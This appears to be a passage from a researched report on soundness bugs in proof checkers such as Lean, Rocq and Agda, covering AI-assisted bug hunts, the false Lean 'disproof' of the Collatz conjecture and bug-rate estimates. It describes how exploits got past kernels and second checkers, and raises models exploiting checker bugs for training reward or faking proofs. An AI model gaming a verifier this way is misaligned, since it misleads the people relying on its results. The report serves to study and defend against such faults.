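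Other bugs in the same list come from code that saves time or space. Agda looks for function arguments that don't affect the result, so that it can treat calls that differ only in those arguments as equal. The analysis did not account for universe levels, so a function that takes a level and returns the universe at that level appeared to ignore its argument. Agda could then treat different universes as the same, which let users move a large type down to a small level.

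One bug came from how Agda saves files, not from its type theory. Agda stores checked modules on disk and writes repeated numbers only once. It treated the floating-point numbers 0.0 and −0.0 as repeats because ordinary comparison counts them as equal. A constant could therefore change from one to the other between the file that proved something about it and the file that used the proof. The difference matters because dividing 1 by 0.0 gives plus infinity, while dividing 1 by −0.0 gives minus infinity. The fix compares the numbers' bits instead.

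### Counting proofs of False

Agda's developers mark proofs of False on their issue tracker with the label `false`. The release notes for version 2.9.0 list 21 closed issues under the heading "Consistency issues". Four of these are regressions, faults that an earlier version introduced. They include the bugs with modules and postulates and two errors in evaluating definitions by cases, dating from versions 2.6.3 and 2.7.0. In one of these errors, evaluating the clauses directly gave a different result from evaluating their compiled form. The fast evaluators in Rocq and Lean had the same kind of mismatch.

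The figure of 21 is the number of reports the developers closed, not the number of bugs in Agda. Thirteen of the reports are numbered between 8683 and 8704 on the tracker, which suggests a concentrated search more than a sudden drop in quality. Some reports concern optional features, such as Cubical Agda, and some titles describe a wrong comparison or evaluation without mentioning a proof of False. The count also excludes known problems that the developers leave open behind an option that `--safe` rejects.

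Comparing releases is also difficult. Agda's notes for version 2.8.0 include some consistency issues but don't list them under a separate heading. One issue's title mentions an inconsistency in Cubical Agda, and another describes a module that "fools the termination checker". A reader who counted only issues under the new heading would find none for 2.8.0 and 21 for 2.9.0.

### A core for Agda

Agda Core, the unfinished project to give Agda a smaller checker, is an answer to the request that Pitts made in 2010. It starts from written rules for which terms have which types. The checker is written in Agda and has to return a derivation showing how the rules give the term its type, rather than just "yes". Agda's own type checker confirms that every derivation it can return follows the rules. Liesnikov and Cockx describe this method in *Building a Correct-by-Construction Type Checker for a Dependently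 Typed Core Language*. Once the core covers enough of the language, Agda could translate users' programs into it and check them again.

Agda Core does not try to prove that its rules are consistent. De Vries contrasts it with MetaRocq, which aims to prove properties of Rocq's theory as well as the correctness of its checker, and which was still incomplete in 2026 after 12 years. Agda Core takes less work but gives a weaker guarantee. A mistake in the rules would carry over into the checker, and since Agda checks Agda Core, a soundness bug in Agda could in principle hide a mistake in the checker's code.

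Two master's theses from June 2026 extended Agda Core. Jacques worked on termination checking. De Vries added records and rules that equate a function or a record with its expanded form, for example f with the function that takes x and returns f(x). De Vries could only describe how such a rule might work for the unit type, which has only one member. Any two terms of this type are equal, however different they look, so the checker needs their type to compare them, but Agda Core compares terms without their types. De Vries cites four bug reports to show that the unit type rule regularly causes trouble in Agda itself.

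The core lacks dependent pattern matching and universe polymorphism, which lets one definition work at many universe levels. Without dependent pattern matching, the core cannot yet recheck the kind of definition where many of Agda's recent bugs arose. At least eight of the 21 consistency issues in version 2.9.0 concern pattern matching or the evaluation of definitions by cases.

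## What happened when AI models were set to search for checker bugs?

People found most of the bugs described so far while writing proofs, maintaining a checker or trying to prove one correct. In 2026 people began using AI models to search for bugs. A model can read a whole kernel, then test each suspected bug by writing a trial proof and running it through the checker. No expert has to grade the attempts, because the checker either accepts or rejects a purported proof of False.

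### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. Stérin gave them a list of past bugs and tips from experts. After about 72 hours of compute, the agents had found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in Lean4Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

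A list of past bugs is a good guide to where the next ones are, because the same parts of Rocq have failed repeatedly. For example, CVE-2026-72705, which VulnCheck credits to Stérin and the security researcher Jonathan Brossard, was another failure of the termination check. A model that has read how the developers fixed one failure can look for cases that the fix missed.

A file that ends in a proof of False does not always reveal a new bug. It may rest on an axiom, switch off a check the kernel normally makes, or repeat a bug the developers already list as unfixed. Somebody has to rule out these false alarms before reporting a bug, though that is usually much less work than finding a contradiction.

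Finding seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean is poor evidence that Lean's kernel was safer. The agents had better tips for Rocq than for Lean. Rocq's kernel also has a termination check, which Lean's lacks, and most of Rocq's recent kernel bugs have been in that check. And the agents missed a bug that Lean did have. It became public in July, and the security catalogue lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as affected, so the kernel the agents examined in March already accepted a proof of False.

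### A leftover variable

By July 2026, models were finding bugs in Lean's official kernel too. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1, released on 22 July.

The bug concerned free variables, which are names that a term uses without introducing them. While a prover works on "if P, then Q", a free variable can stand for the assumed proof of P. The finished proof must no longer contain that variable, because nobody has assumed P outside the "if". When P is False, a leftover variable would count as a proof of False. Lean's kernel tested for leftover variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque constants, whose values it checks once and then hides from later proofs. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), the repair extends the test to opaque constants.

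Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel can exploit this bug. Lean's developers argued in the release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) that the bug therefore created no new line of attack, since such a metaprogram, if malicious, already has "blunter" ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which writes a proof out as text and checks it in a separate process.

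This is reassuring for an auditor who uses Comparator. But a trainer who compiles a model's file and checks only whether Lean reports an error runs the model's metaprograms in the same process as the kernel. That trainer was exposed to Hulin's bug and is still exposed to the cruder methods.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The best-known case began three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. No one has proved or disproved the conjecture in nearly a century, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

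On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms. Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. Version 4.32.2, which includes the fix, is also dated 28 July.

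The hole was in the private copies that Lean's kernel makes, as described earlier, to check nested inductive types such as trees built from lists of smaller trees. The trouble came from phantom parameters, inputs to a type that none of its constructors' fields mention. For example, let `Box A n` be a type of boxes that hold one member of A and carry a number n as a label. The label makes `Box A 1` and `Box A 2` different types, but no box contains a number. Now suppose somebody declares a type of trees in which a tree can contain a box of trees:

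1. The declaration mentions `Box Tree n`, where n may be any term the author likes.
2. The kernel makes a private copy of the box type for trees. Each box in the copy holds a tree. The label n does not appear in the copy, because no field mentions it.
3. The kernel checks the types of everything in the trees and the copy, and so never looks at n.
4. The kernel puts `Box Tree n` back in place of the copy and stores the declaration as checked.

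The label could therefore be a term that breaks the typing rules. The kernel treated that term as sound from then on, so an author who chose it carefully could use it to prove False.

Lean's front end checks the label and rejects the declaration if a user types it in the normal way. To exploit the bug, a metaprogram had to send the declaration straight to the kernel. The kernel, which everyone relies on, was less strict here than the untrusted front end.

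### How one term got past two checkers

Nanoda did check the label, so the gap in Lean's kernel was not enough to make it accept Kumar's proof. Nanoda accepted the proof because of what the label contained.

The label was a malformed projection. A projection reads a field from a record and specifies the record's type. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a regression test based on Kumar's proof, describes a projection for a type C applied to a value of an unrelated type W. A checker must reject such a term. A record type can have a proof of False as one of its fields, which is harmless as long as nobody can build such a record. But if a checker lets users read that field from another type of record, they get a proof of False.

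The old version of nanoda checked the type named in a projection but did not compare it with the type of the value. Lean's kernel had an independent bug that made it skip one term in the proof. The proof passed both checkers because the old nanoda accepted that term.

The exploit also needed a trick with hashes, short numbers that a program computes from terms to look them up quickly. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a copy of the bug's entry in the international catalogue of security flaws, the published exploit pads two expressions until their hashes and approximate depths match, which defeats the kernel's caching. According to the entry, this padding is the technique for reaching the flaw, not its cause.

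Jeremy Chen had reported the projection bug in nanoda, and the fix came a few days before Kumar published and a week before Gopinathan's report. Anyone who checked the disproof on 25 July with an up-to-date nanoda should have seen it fail. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner's hypothesis is that models strong enough to find this bug had just become available, which could be true even if the model had seen the report. If the model did use the report, public bug reports have become more dangerous for anyone slow to update, since a model can quickly turn one into a working exploit.

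Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Mario Carneiro had been working on a proof that Lean4Lean is correct, but the proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura thinks that completing it would have exposed the bug, much as an earlier part of the proof work exposed the overflow.

### What had Kumar asked the AI to do?

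The evidence suggests that Kumar, rather than an AI model acting by itself, found the kernel bug used in the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It would be alarming if a model trying to settle the conjecture had found the bug by itself and presented the result as a disproof. De Moura writes that Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, by two authors who call themselves Max and Thomas, more directly credits Kumar with finding the bug and using it "cheekily" in the launch of a company. The company uses Candle, the verified clone of HOL Light that Kumar co-wrote, so a failure of Lean's unverified kernel was good publicity for the company.

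In December, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. He did not name the Collatz disproof, but it fits this description, so the model was most likely helping a person who wanted a false proof. It is unclear how much of the exploit the model devised.

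Whatever Kumar's instructions were, the case is still informative about what a model can do when training rewards it for accepted proofs. A person with AI help produced a proof of a false statement that two checkers both accepted. The case doesn't show whether models have done this during training without being asked.

People quickly realized the disproof was invalid. Max writes that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, explains that it was easy to find because the malformed type produced an error when written out as ordinary source code, and another when someone tried to inspect it in Lean's editor. The type could also enter Lean only through commands that ordinary proofs don't need.

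Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether this will last. Max wins if, within a year of the post, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and experts on Lean's forum need at least 48 hours to find a flaw in it. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas bet against this, but he worries about small exploits inside very large proofs. Some Lean projects are already very large. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentioned one of more than 50 million lines, about 20 times the size of Mathlib.

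### Conflicting advice on which versions were safe

Users who wanted to know whether they had a faulty kernel got different answers depending on which notice they read.

| Notice | Affected versions | First version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's release notes, 28 July | no range given | 4.32.2 |
| Brossard's advisory, 2 August | all up to 4.31.0, and nightly builds up to 27 July | the nightly build of 29 July; no stable release |
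| Security catalogue, 20 August | all before 4.32.2, and 4.33.0-rc1 | 4.32.2 |

Brossard (2026) published the advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, on a software security mailing list. It describes 4.31.0 as the latest stable release at the time of the exploit, although version 4.32.1 had come out three days before Kumar's disproof. It also says that no stable release contains the fix, but it was published five days after the date on Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) and one day after de Moura announced that patch releases were out.

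Because of this mistake, someone using version 4.32.1 could have concluded from Brossard's advisory that they were safe, when they were not. The later catalogue entry agrees with Lean's notes. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the entry, listed the affected versions in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* as those below 4.32.2 and those up to 4.33.0-rc1. Read literally, the second range includes the repaired version 4.32.2. The catalogue entry avoids this ambiguity by naming 4.33.0-rc1 alone instead of a range up to it.

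The notices also disagree about the cause. Brossard writes that Lean's kernel failed to check the record type named in a projection, and the catalogue entry repeats this alongside the missing check on parameters. De Moura attributes the projection fault to nanoda alone. The repair, which makes Lean's kernel check the types of phantom parameters, supports de Moura's account. It would not have stopped the exploit if the kernel's ordinary check let malformed projections through.

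Lean's notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug and Gopinathan with reporting it, while the catalogue lists Gopinathan as the finder and Kumar under "other". Brossard rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10 (high), and VulnCheck rated it 6.8 (medium) on a newer version of the scale.

Brossard built a separate proof of 0 = 1 for Lean 4.31.0 and ran it with Lean's strictest kernel setting. It passed, with no axioms listed. It also passed when he replayed it with leanchecker, as expected, because leanchecker runs the same kernel again.

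### The faults that OpenAI's security model found

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August, the search had led to six changes. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list these six along with the repairs for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs and four others that only harden the kernel, making 12 in all. The notes describe five of the 12 as fixes for soundness bugs or issues and a sixth as a possible soundness fix.

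| Fault | Found by | Status in the notes | Affects users of Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in opaque constants | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | soundness bug | no |
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Kumar, with AI assistance | soundness bug | yes |
| Leftover variables elsewhere | OpenAI's model | possible soundness issue | no |
| A fault in the module system | OpenAI's model | soundness issue | no |
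| Levels that equal Prop without looking like it | OpenAI's model | soundness bug | yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own | OpenAI's model | soundness bug | no |

The last column assumes that Comparator uses only Lean's official kernel. De Moura writes that nanoda caught all the faults OpenAI's model found, so running both checkers protected users against them.

The clash of names resembles the bug in Rocq's native compiler that merged two names into one. When Lean's kernel makes private copies for nested types, it gives them names containing `_nested`. A metaprogram could give its own type such a name, and the kernel could then confuse that type with a copy. The kernel now rejects these names.

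The fault with levels can keep the kernel from recognising a proposition. Prop, Lean's universe of propositions, is universe level 0, but a level can also be a longer expression that works out to 0. A kernel that misses this may skip the restriction on what users can extract from proofs. Lean needs that restriction because it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, one can prove "there is a natural number" by giving 0 or by giving 1, and the two proofs are equal. If users could extract the number, they would get 0 from one proof and 1 from the other, and 0 = 1 would follow.

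The other two changes from OpenAI's search did not fix any known soundness bug. One affects only definitions marked as partial or unsafe, and the other makes the kernel simplify levels more thoroughly when it handles inductive types.

Max raises the possibility that OpenAI found some of these bugs because a model in training had exploited them for reward, but the post offers no specific evidence for this. De Moura's account, by contrast, describes a person assisting with a search.

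### Would it help to ban metaprograms?

Exploiting any of the bugs known by 1 August required a metaprogram. Some people therefore suggested that Lean should restrict metaprogramming to prevent such attacks. De Moura called this misguided. The front end is untrusted by design, and the kernel's soundness cannot depend on an untrusted program not building a bad term. An attacker could also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering its memory.

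De Moura is right about where the repair belongs, but a trainer can restrict submissions more than the developer of a public tool can. If a model submits only the body of a proof, and the trainer's program inserts it under a fixed statement, the model cannot hand over compiled files. Rejecting submissions that contain metaprograms would have blocked the known routes to all of these bugs, but metaprograms are hard to recognise. Lean lets users redefine its syntax, even for the word `theorem`, so a filter that searches for forbidden words may miss some, as filters for `native_decide` did.

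### The hunt continues in August

De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening," a comment quoted in Brossard's advisory. On 24 August he published a second postmortem, on what he called the kernel soundness bug hunt. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September 2026, the developers analysed and fixed three soundness issues "found with AI adversarial testing" and added a series of defensive checks.

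One soundness fix from this period again concerned recognising propositions. To decide whether a term was a proposition, the kernel computed the term's type, simplified it as far as possible, and checked whether the result was Prop. Sometimes the simplification got stuck before reaching any universe. The kernel should then have rejected the term as malformed, but it treated the term as a non-proposition. This bypassed the rule against extracting data from proofs and made it possible to prove False.

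According to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda also accepted this bogus proof. In the Collatz case, Kumar's exploit had needed a second, unrelated bug to get past nanoda, which de Moura found reassuring on 1 August. This time, a proof written to exploit one fault got past both programs, presumably because nanoda made the same decision in much the same way. Users who followed the official advice and ran Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda may have had no protection.

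The faulty equality cache described earlier also came to light that August, but nanoda rejected the false proof in that case.

The developers also returned to the Collatz bug. The first repair made the kernel check that a phantom parameter had a valid type. Arthur Adjedj, who was also working on the kernel, raised a related case in which every type may be valid but a parameter does not stay fixed as it should. In a declaration of `Tree A`, for example, the type should occur only as `Tree A` and not as `Tree` applied to something else. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0-rc2 (2026), the kernel's checks could miss occurrences of the wrong kind, for instance when a computation erased them. The kernel now rejects them.

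Lean's developers fixed eight soundness bugs in the kernel in less than eight weeks, if the lists for versions 4.33.0 and 4.34.0 do not overlap. The record from 2021 to the spring of 2026 has six or seven. Most of the eight bugs were old, so the increase reflects a change in the search more than a decline in the code. The developers may also have broadened their definition of a soundness bug. Before 2026, they might not have counted a fault that only a metaprogram running in the kernel's own process could exploit.

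The models did not confine themselves to kernels either. GPT-5.6 helped Trail of Bits find the string-slicing fault in Lean's compiled code.

### Should the kernel do less?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws on the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) to argue that inductive types and recursive functions do not belong in a kernel. He cites Bertrand Russell, who compared postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to honest toil.

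Isabelle constructs an inductive type roughly as follows. To define the natural numbers, it starts with the operation that turns any set into the set containing zero and the successors of its members. The set of natural numbers is the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged, and induction follows from its being the smallest. For recursive functions, Isabelle's tools start from an ordering in which nothing can decrease forever and prove by induction that the function exists. A mistake in any of these steps leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem.

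Paulson's argument fits the summer's bugs well. At least three of them (the phantom parameters, the clash of names and the badly behaved parameters) were in code for inductive types, and Isabelle's kernel has no such code. But Paulson admits that the work is "like breaking rocks" and that he does not know exactly why systems like Lean cannot do the same. He also doubts whether independent checkers have been worthwhile, and this one case is not enough evidence to settle that dispute.

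Breitner provided a partial answer less than three weeks later, on 17 August, when he announced `lean-inductive-models`. This tool builds any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the expected rules. But a proof has to cite these rules as theorems, whereas Lean's kernel applies the same rules automatically, as steps of computation, whenever it compares two terms. Existing Lean proofs constantly rely on this, so the developers could not simply remove inductive types from the kernel.

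Breitner also thinks people exaggerated the danger of nested types. The theory behind them always seemed plausible to him, and he expected mistakes in the "hairy bookkeeping" of the implementation. De Moura likewise describes the Collatz bug as an error in the code rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The developers have since begun to simplify the kernel. Adjedj is making the changes, and Breitner is checking each one against con-leche, a new checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under his supervision.

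## How often do checkers fail, how long do the bugs last, and who finds them?

The usual estimate for Rocq is one soundness bug a year. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), which describes an effort to verify Rocq's kernel, reports accepted proofs of False "at least once a year". It attributes them to the implementation, since nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules in 30 years. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) gives an average of one critical bug a year, and Stérin, who ran the Claude search of March 2026, has used the same figure. Both papers cite the developers' public list, so their estimates are hardly independent. Paulson's figure for Isabelle is about one error a decade.

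Counting the known cases gives higher rates for both systems, but the result depends on what one counts.

### A rule for counting

The comparison below counts defects that let a system report a false statement as proved without any visible sign, such as an extra axiom or a `sorry` in the text. It excludes false axioms that users add, options that the documentation marks as unsafe, and valid proofs of the wrong statement.

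It also excludes the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found, because Lean lists an extra axiom for that proof. The same rule excludes Isabelle's 2025 evaluator bug, because Isabelle records the use of an oracle, and it also excludes the release that accepted `sorry`. Counting those two would raise Isabelle's total from three to five.

Bugs in third-party libraries are harder to classify. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1 warn that the kernel's arithmetic library, GMP, can make Lean's results wrong in corner cases if the GMP version is older than 6.3.0. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The count excludes this bug because the notes include no proof of False that exploits it.

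The rule doesn't fit two of the systems well. Rocq's figure includes every fixed bug on the Coq developers' list, even six conflicts with library axioms and one bug that never reached a stable release. Without those seven, the total would be 42. Agda's figure counts reports rather than bugs, and consists of the 21 closed in version 2.9.0 plus four older problems.

| | Rocq | Lean 4 | Isabelle | HOL provers | Agda |
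|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs counted | 49 | 14 | 3 | 2 | about 25 reports |
| Period | 2004–2024 | 2021–2026 | 2005–2026 | 1986–2026 | 2009–2026 |
| Bugs per year | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Median lifetime | 2.7 years | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Longest known lifetime | 19 years | about 3 years | many years | unknown | almost 10 years |
| Found by developers | 36 (73%) | none known | none known | unknown | mostly unknown |
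| Found by users and outside researchers | 8 (16%) | 5 (36%) | 3 (100%) | unknown | mostly unknown |
| Found by independent checkers | 0 | 0 | 0 | none known | none known |
| Found by AI or with its help | 0 | 8 (57%) | 0 | none known | unknown |
| Found jointly, or finder unclear | 5 (10%) | 1 (7%) | 0 | 2 (100%) | mostly unknown |

Lean's 14 bugs are the six kernel failures from before the summer of 2026 and the eight that its developers fixed that summer. Lean's longest bug lifetime starts at the first stable release of Lean 4, in September 2023. The two bugs in the HOL provers are the stray variables and stray type variables in early versions of HOL. The table excludes the seven bugs that Claude found in Rocq, which came after the period it covers.

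Rocq and Lean have the same average rate, but neither rate was steady. Rocq's developers fixed six of the 49 bugs before 2014 and the other 43 from 2014 to 2024. People found more than half of Lean's bugs in one summer.

The row for independent checkers is consistent with Paulson's statement in July 2026 that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Coqchk exposed one bug in Rocq, but it shares too much code with the kernel to count as independent. The zeros are weak evidence against second checkers, because two checkers can disagree only if somebody gives them a bad proof, and people rarely write one by accident.

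### How long Rocq's bugs lasted

Only Rocq's list is detailed enough to calculate a median bug lifetime. For 40 of its 49 bugs, we can estimate at least roughly when the bug began and ended, using the entries and the release dates of the versions they name. Ten of these 40 bugs were gone within about a year, and eight lasted more than ten years. The median lifetime is 2.7 years, and the mean is 5.2 years because a few very long-lived bugs raise it.

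The median lifetime is probably too low. Of the remaining nine bugs, one never reached a stable release, one has contradictory dates, and seven, mostly old bugs, have no known start date. If the eight that reached a stable release all lasted longer than four years, the median would rise to about four years.

The short-lived bugs tend to be in new features, like the three memory bugs that appeared in version 8.13 and were gone within a year. The long-lived ones are in code that had worked for everyone for years, like the module check that ignored restrictions on inductive types. Carneiro explains that testing misses such bugs because they tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test.

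Two of the bugs of 2026 were in Rocq's guard checker. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one that lasted about 18 months. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* lists every earlier version as affected by the other. If that range is accurate, the bug is older than any on the developers' list, but an advisory may give such a range because nobody has tested the old versions.

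### How many bugs are waiting?

Past rates and lifetimes allow an estimate of how many undiscovered bugs a checker contains at any moment. The tool is Little's law, a result from the theory of queues. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for 15 minutes on average, the shop contains five customers on average. In general:

stock = arrival rate × mean lifetime

Nobody can directly observe how often developers introduce bugs. But over a long and steady period, the number of bugs repaired must equal the number introduced, so the repair rate can be used to estimate the rate of introduction.

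Rocq had 21 bugs in its typing rules, modules, universes and primitive projections in 20 years, or about one a year. The 17 with known dates lasted 6.5 years on average. The other four have no start date, and one is listed only as having begun "a long time ago", so seven years is a reasonable round figure. With one new bug a year and each lasting seven years, about seven would be present at any given time.

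For all 49 bugs the same calculation gives 2.4 × 5.2, or about 12.

We can check the estimates by counting the bugs later found in version 8.6, which was current at the start of 2017. It had seven bugs from the narrower group, assuming one of unknown age was already present, and 13 of all kinds. These counts come from the same list as the estimates, so they show only that treating the flow of bugs as steady caused little error for that date.

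The search with Claude in March 2026 found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It is tempting to conclude that the estimate was right and the search found everything, but there are good reasons to think that the match is luck:

- The search did not find everything. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* credits Yann Leray with a bug that was still in version 9.2.0. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* credits Gaëtan Gilbert with another. If neither was among the seven, the stock was at least nine.
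- The estimate covers only bugs that somebody eventually found. A bug that no one has noticed has no recorded lifetime, so the true stock is larger by an unknown amount.
- Bugs don't leave at a steady rate. Forty-three repairs in one decade after six in the previous one is a long way from the shop with its regular customers.
- The choice of seven over 12 depends on which components one includes. Even if the average were exactly seven, random variation would often produce a stock of four or ten.

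The estimate is too low for Lean. People found six bugs in it between January 2021 and the spring of 2026, a little over one a year. Even if each had lasted three years, the law would predict three or four undiscovered bugs, but searches that summer found eight. The number of past discoveries depends on how hard people looked, so an estimate based on it is best read as a lower limit, and a stronger searcher should expect to find more.

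### Why do the rates differ so much?

By this count, Rocq and Lean each have about 17 times as many bugs a year as Isabelle. The most obvious possible explanation is kernel size. A Hacker News commenter attributed HOL Light's good record to its trusted core of only 676 lines (Adams counted about 900).

Size alone does not explain the ranking. By Adams's count, Isabelle has more trusted code than Rocq, though that figure includes parsing and printing code. Lean is a better test of whether size matters, because its kernel had no known soundness bugs until the developers extended it for Lean 4. This suggests that the function of the added code matters more than its length.

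Even a tiny checker can fail. Metamath is a proof system designed to be as simple as possible in theory, and its verifiers do little more than move symbols around. Another participant in the discussion reported finding soundness bugs in a couple of major Metamath verifiers, and attributed them to the project having few users and even fewer people who read the code.

Counting the kernel's lines also leaves out the software the kernel runs on. One of the three bugs that OpenAI's models found in August 2026 was in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for every Lean program, so reading every line of the kernel's logic would not have revealed it. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of how many places refer to each object. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, a constructed input could push this count past its maximum on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.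 Lean would then reuse memory that was still in use, and an attacker could exploit this to prove False.

Paulson's explanation is that some logics build recursion and inductive types into the kernel while others derive them. Rocq's bug list gives a rough idea of how much this explains. Of the 58 bugs up to August 2026, the termination check accounts for 12 and the rules for inductive types account for another eight, or about a third in total.

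This supports Paulson's argument, but removing all 20 bugs would leave Rocq with about 1.7 a year, still 12 times Isabelle's rate. Fast evaluators account for another 19 bugs. His argument covers these only indirectly, since a prover that derives recursion can still adopt a fast evaluator, as Isabelle did. Removing both groups would leave Rocq with about 0.8 bugs a year, roughly six times Isabelle's rate.

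The features also serve a purpose. A commenter in a second Hacker News thread pointed out that the proofs stored by a system like Rocq must not become absurdly large, and that Rocq's proofs are supposed to contain programs that run reasonably well. Both aims are harder to meet if every computation has to go through a long derivation.

### Does the count measure quality or searching?

The person who found the Metamath bugs doubted that anyone could compare designs by their reported bug rates. Users find some bugs by accident when they do something unusual, so the number reported depends partly on how many people use each feature. It also depends on how many people read the code, because other bugs are found only when somebody looks for holes in it. A system with few users and few readers would therefore look reliable by this measure even if it had many bugs.

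Someone replied that Isabelle and HOL Light are among the oldest and most widely used provers, so a consistently lower bug rate would still be interesting. They cited Amazon's hypervisor correctness proof, which is 260,000 lines checked in Isabelle. This answers the objection that nobody uses these systems, but having many users does not mean that many people examine the kernel.

Rocq's list suggests that examining the kernel matters more for finding bugs than having many users. Four people, Gilbert, Dénès, Pédrot and Melquiond, helped find 31 of the 49 bugs. Users who took no part in development found eight, even though they far outnumber the developers. If those four had worked on another prover, the table might look quite different.

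Record keeping also affects the ranking. Rocq has its public list, and for most kernel repairs, Lean's release notes now indicate whether the repair was a soundness fix. Isabelle has no comparable record, and the change that very probably repaired its 2025 evaluator bug was recorded without mention of a proof of False. A participant in the first Hacker News thread passed on a story about the first version of Isabelle's parallel kernel. To avoid waiting, that kernel could use a theorem on the promise that its proof would follow. It supposedly let someone fulfil such a promise with a proof that relied on the same promise. The story has no date, version or finder, so it is not in the table, but an Isabelle list kept with equal care might well include it.

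The difference between the designs is probably real, because some of Rocq's bugs could not exist in an Isabelle kernel, but the factor of 17 deserves little trust. An equally long AI search of Isabelle and HOL4, with equally good expert tips, would be better evidence of their relative quality than these histories are.

### Has a bug ever spoiled a published theorem?

There seems to be no known case of a published theorem turning out to be false because a proof assistant accepted a faulty proof written in good faith. None of the 49 entries on Rocq's list mentions one, and Paulson had never seen one by 2012. No soundness bug has overturned any of the well-known formalised theorems that Hales (2026) lists in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, which include the odd-order theorem, the Kepler conjecture and optimal sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions.

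The closest thing to such a case is in Rocq's own libraries. For almost 18 years, the library of sets assumed an axiom that contradicted the termination check, so formally every theorem that used the axiom was unsupported. But the library's proofs had not used the contradiction, and the fix was to tighten the termination check rather than give up the library's theorems.

Upgrading to a repaired version of a checker tests whether any proofs relied on the bug. The new version rechecks a project's existing proofs, and any that needed the bug should fail. Large libraries have been through many such upgrades. Rechecking is better evidence than an absence of complaints, although it can't reveal a proof that relies on a bug still in the checker.

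Honest projects also avoid much of the bug-prone code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiling a program preserves its meaning. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, its proofs call Rocq's bytecode machine directly in only a few places and never call the native compiler directly, though the tactics they use may do so. CompCert also never switches off the termination check. Most of the 19 evaluator bugs therefore had little chance to affect it.

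The known damage has come from mistakes other than soundness bugs. One Hacker News commenter quoted a blog post about a student whose submitted Isabelle work was "almost entirely incorrect". One proof had got stuck, and Isabelle had carried on as if it would succeed. Isabelle marked the place in colour, and a check from the command line would have rejected the file, so this was not a soundness bug. Carneiro reports an error in an earlier pen-and-paper proof about Lean's type theory. The proof sorted typing arguments into layers, but substituting one term into another could move an argument to a higher layer than the proof allowed. Carneiro downgraded two theorems to conjectures, but the consistency result was unaffected because it had another proof.

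A clean record also gives an upper bound on the rate of harm. If people had rechecked 1,000 independent projects on repaired versions and found none that relied on a bug, the statistical "rule of three" would put the rate below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But this bound would apply only to similar projects, whose authors were trying to prove true things. All three August bugs in Lean needed deliberately constructed input, which such authors have no reason to write.

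AI-written proofs have a much shorter record. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and soon withdrew three over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which seems to favour machine checking. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) cautions that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before people can rely on it, and that nobody had yet applied them systematically to this release.

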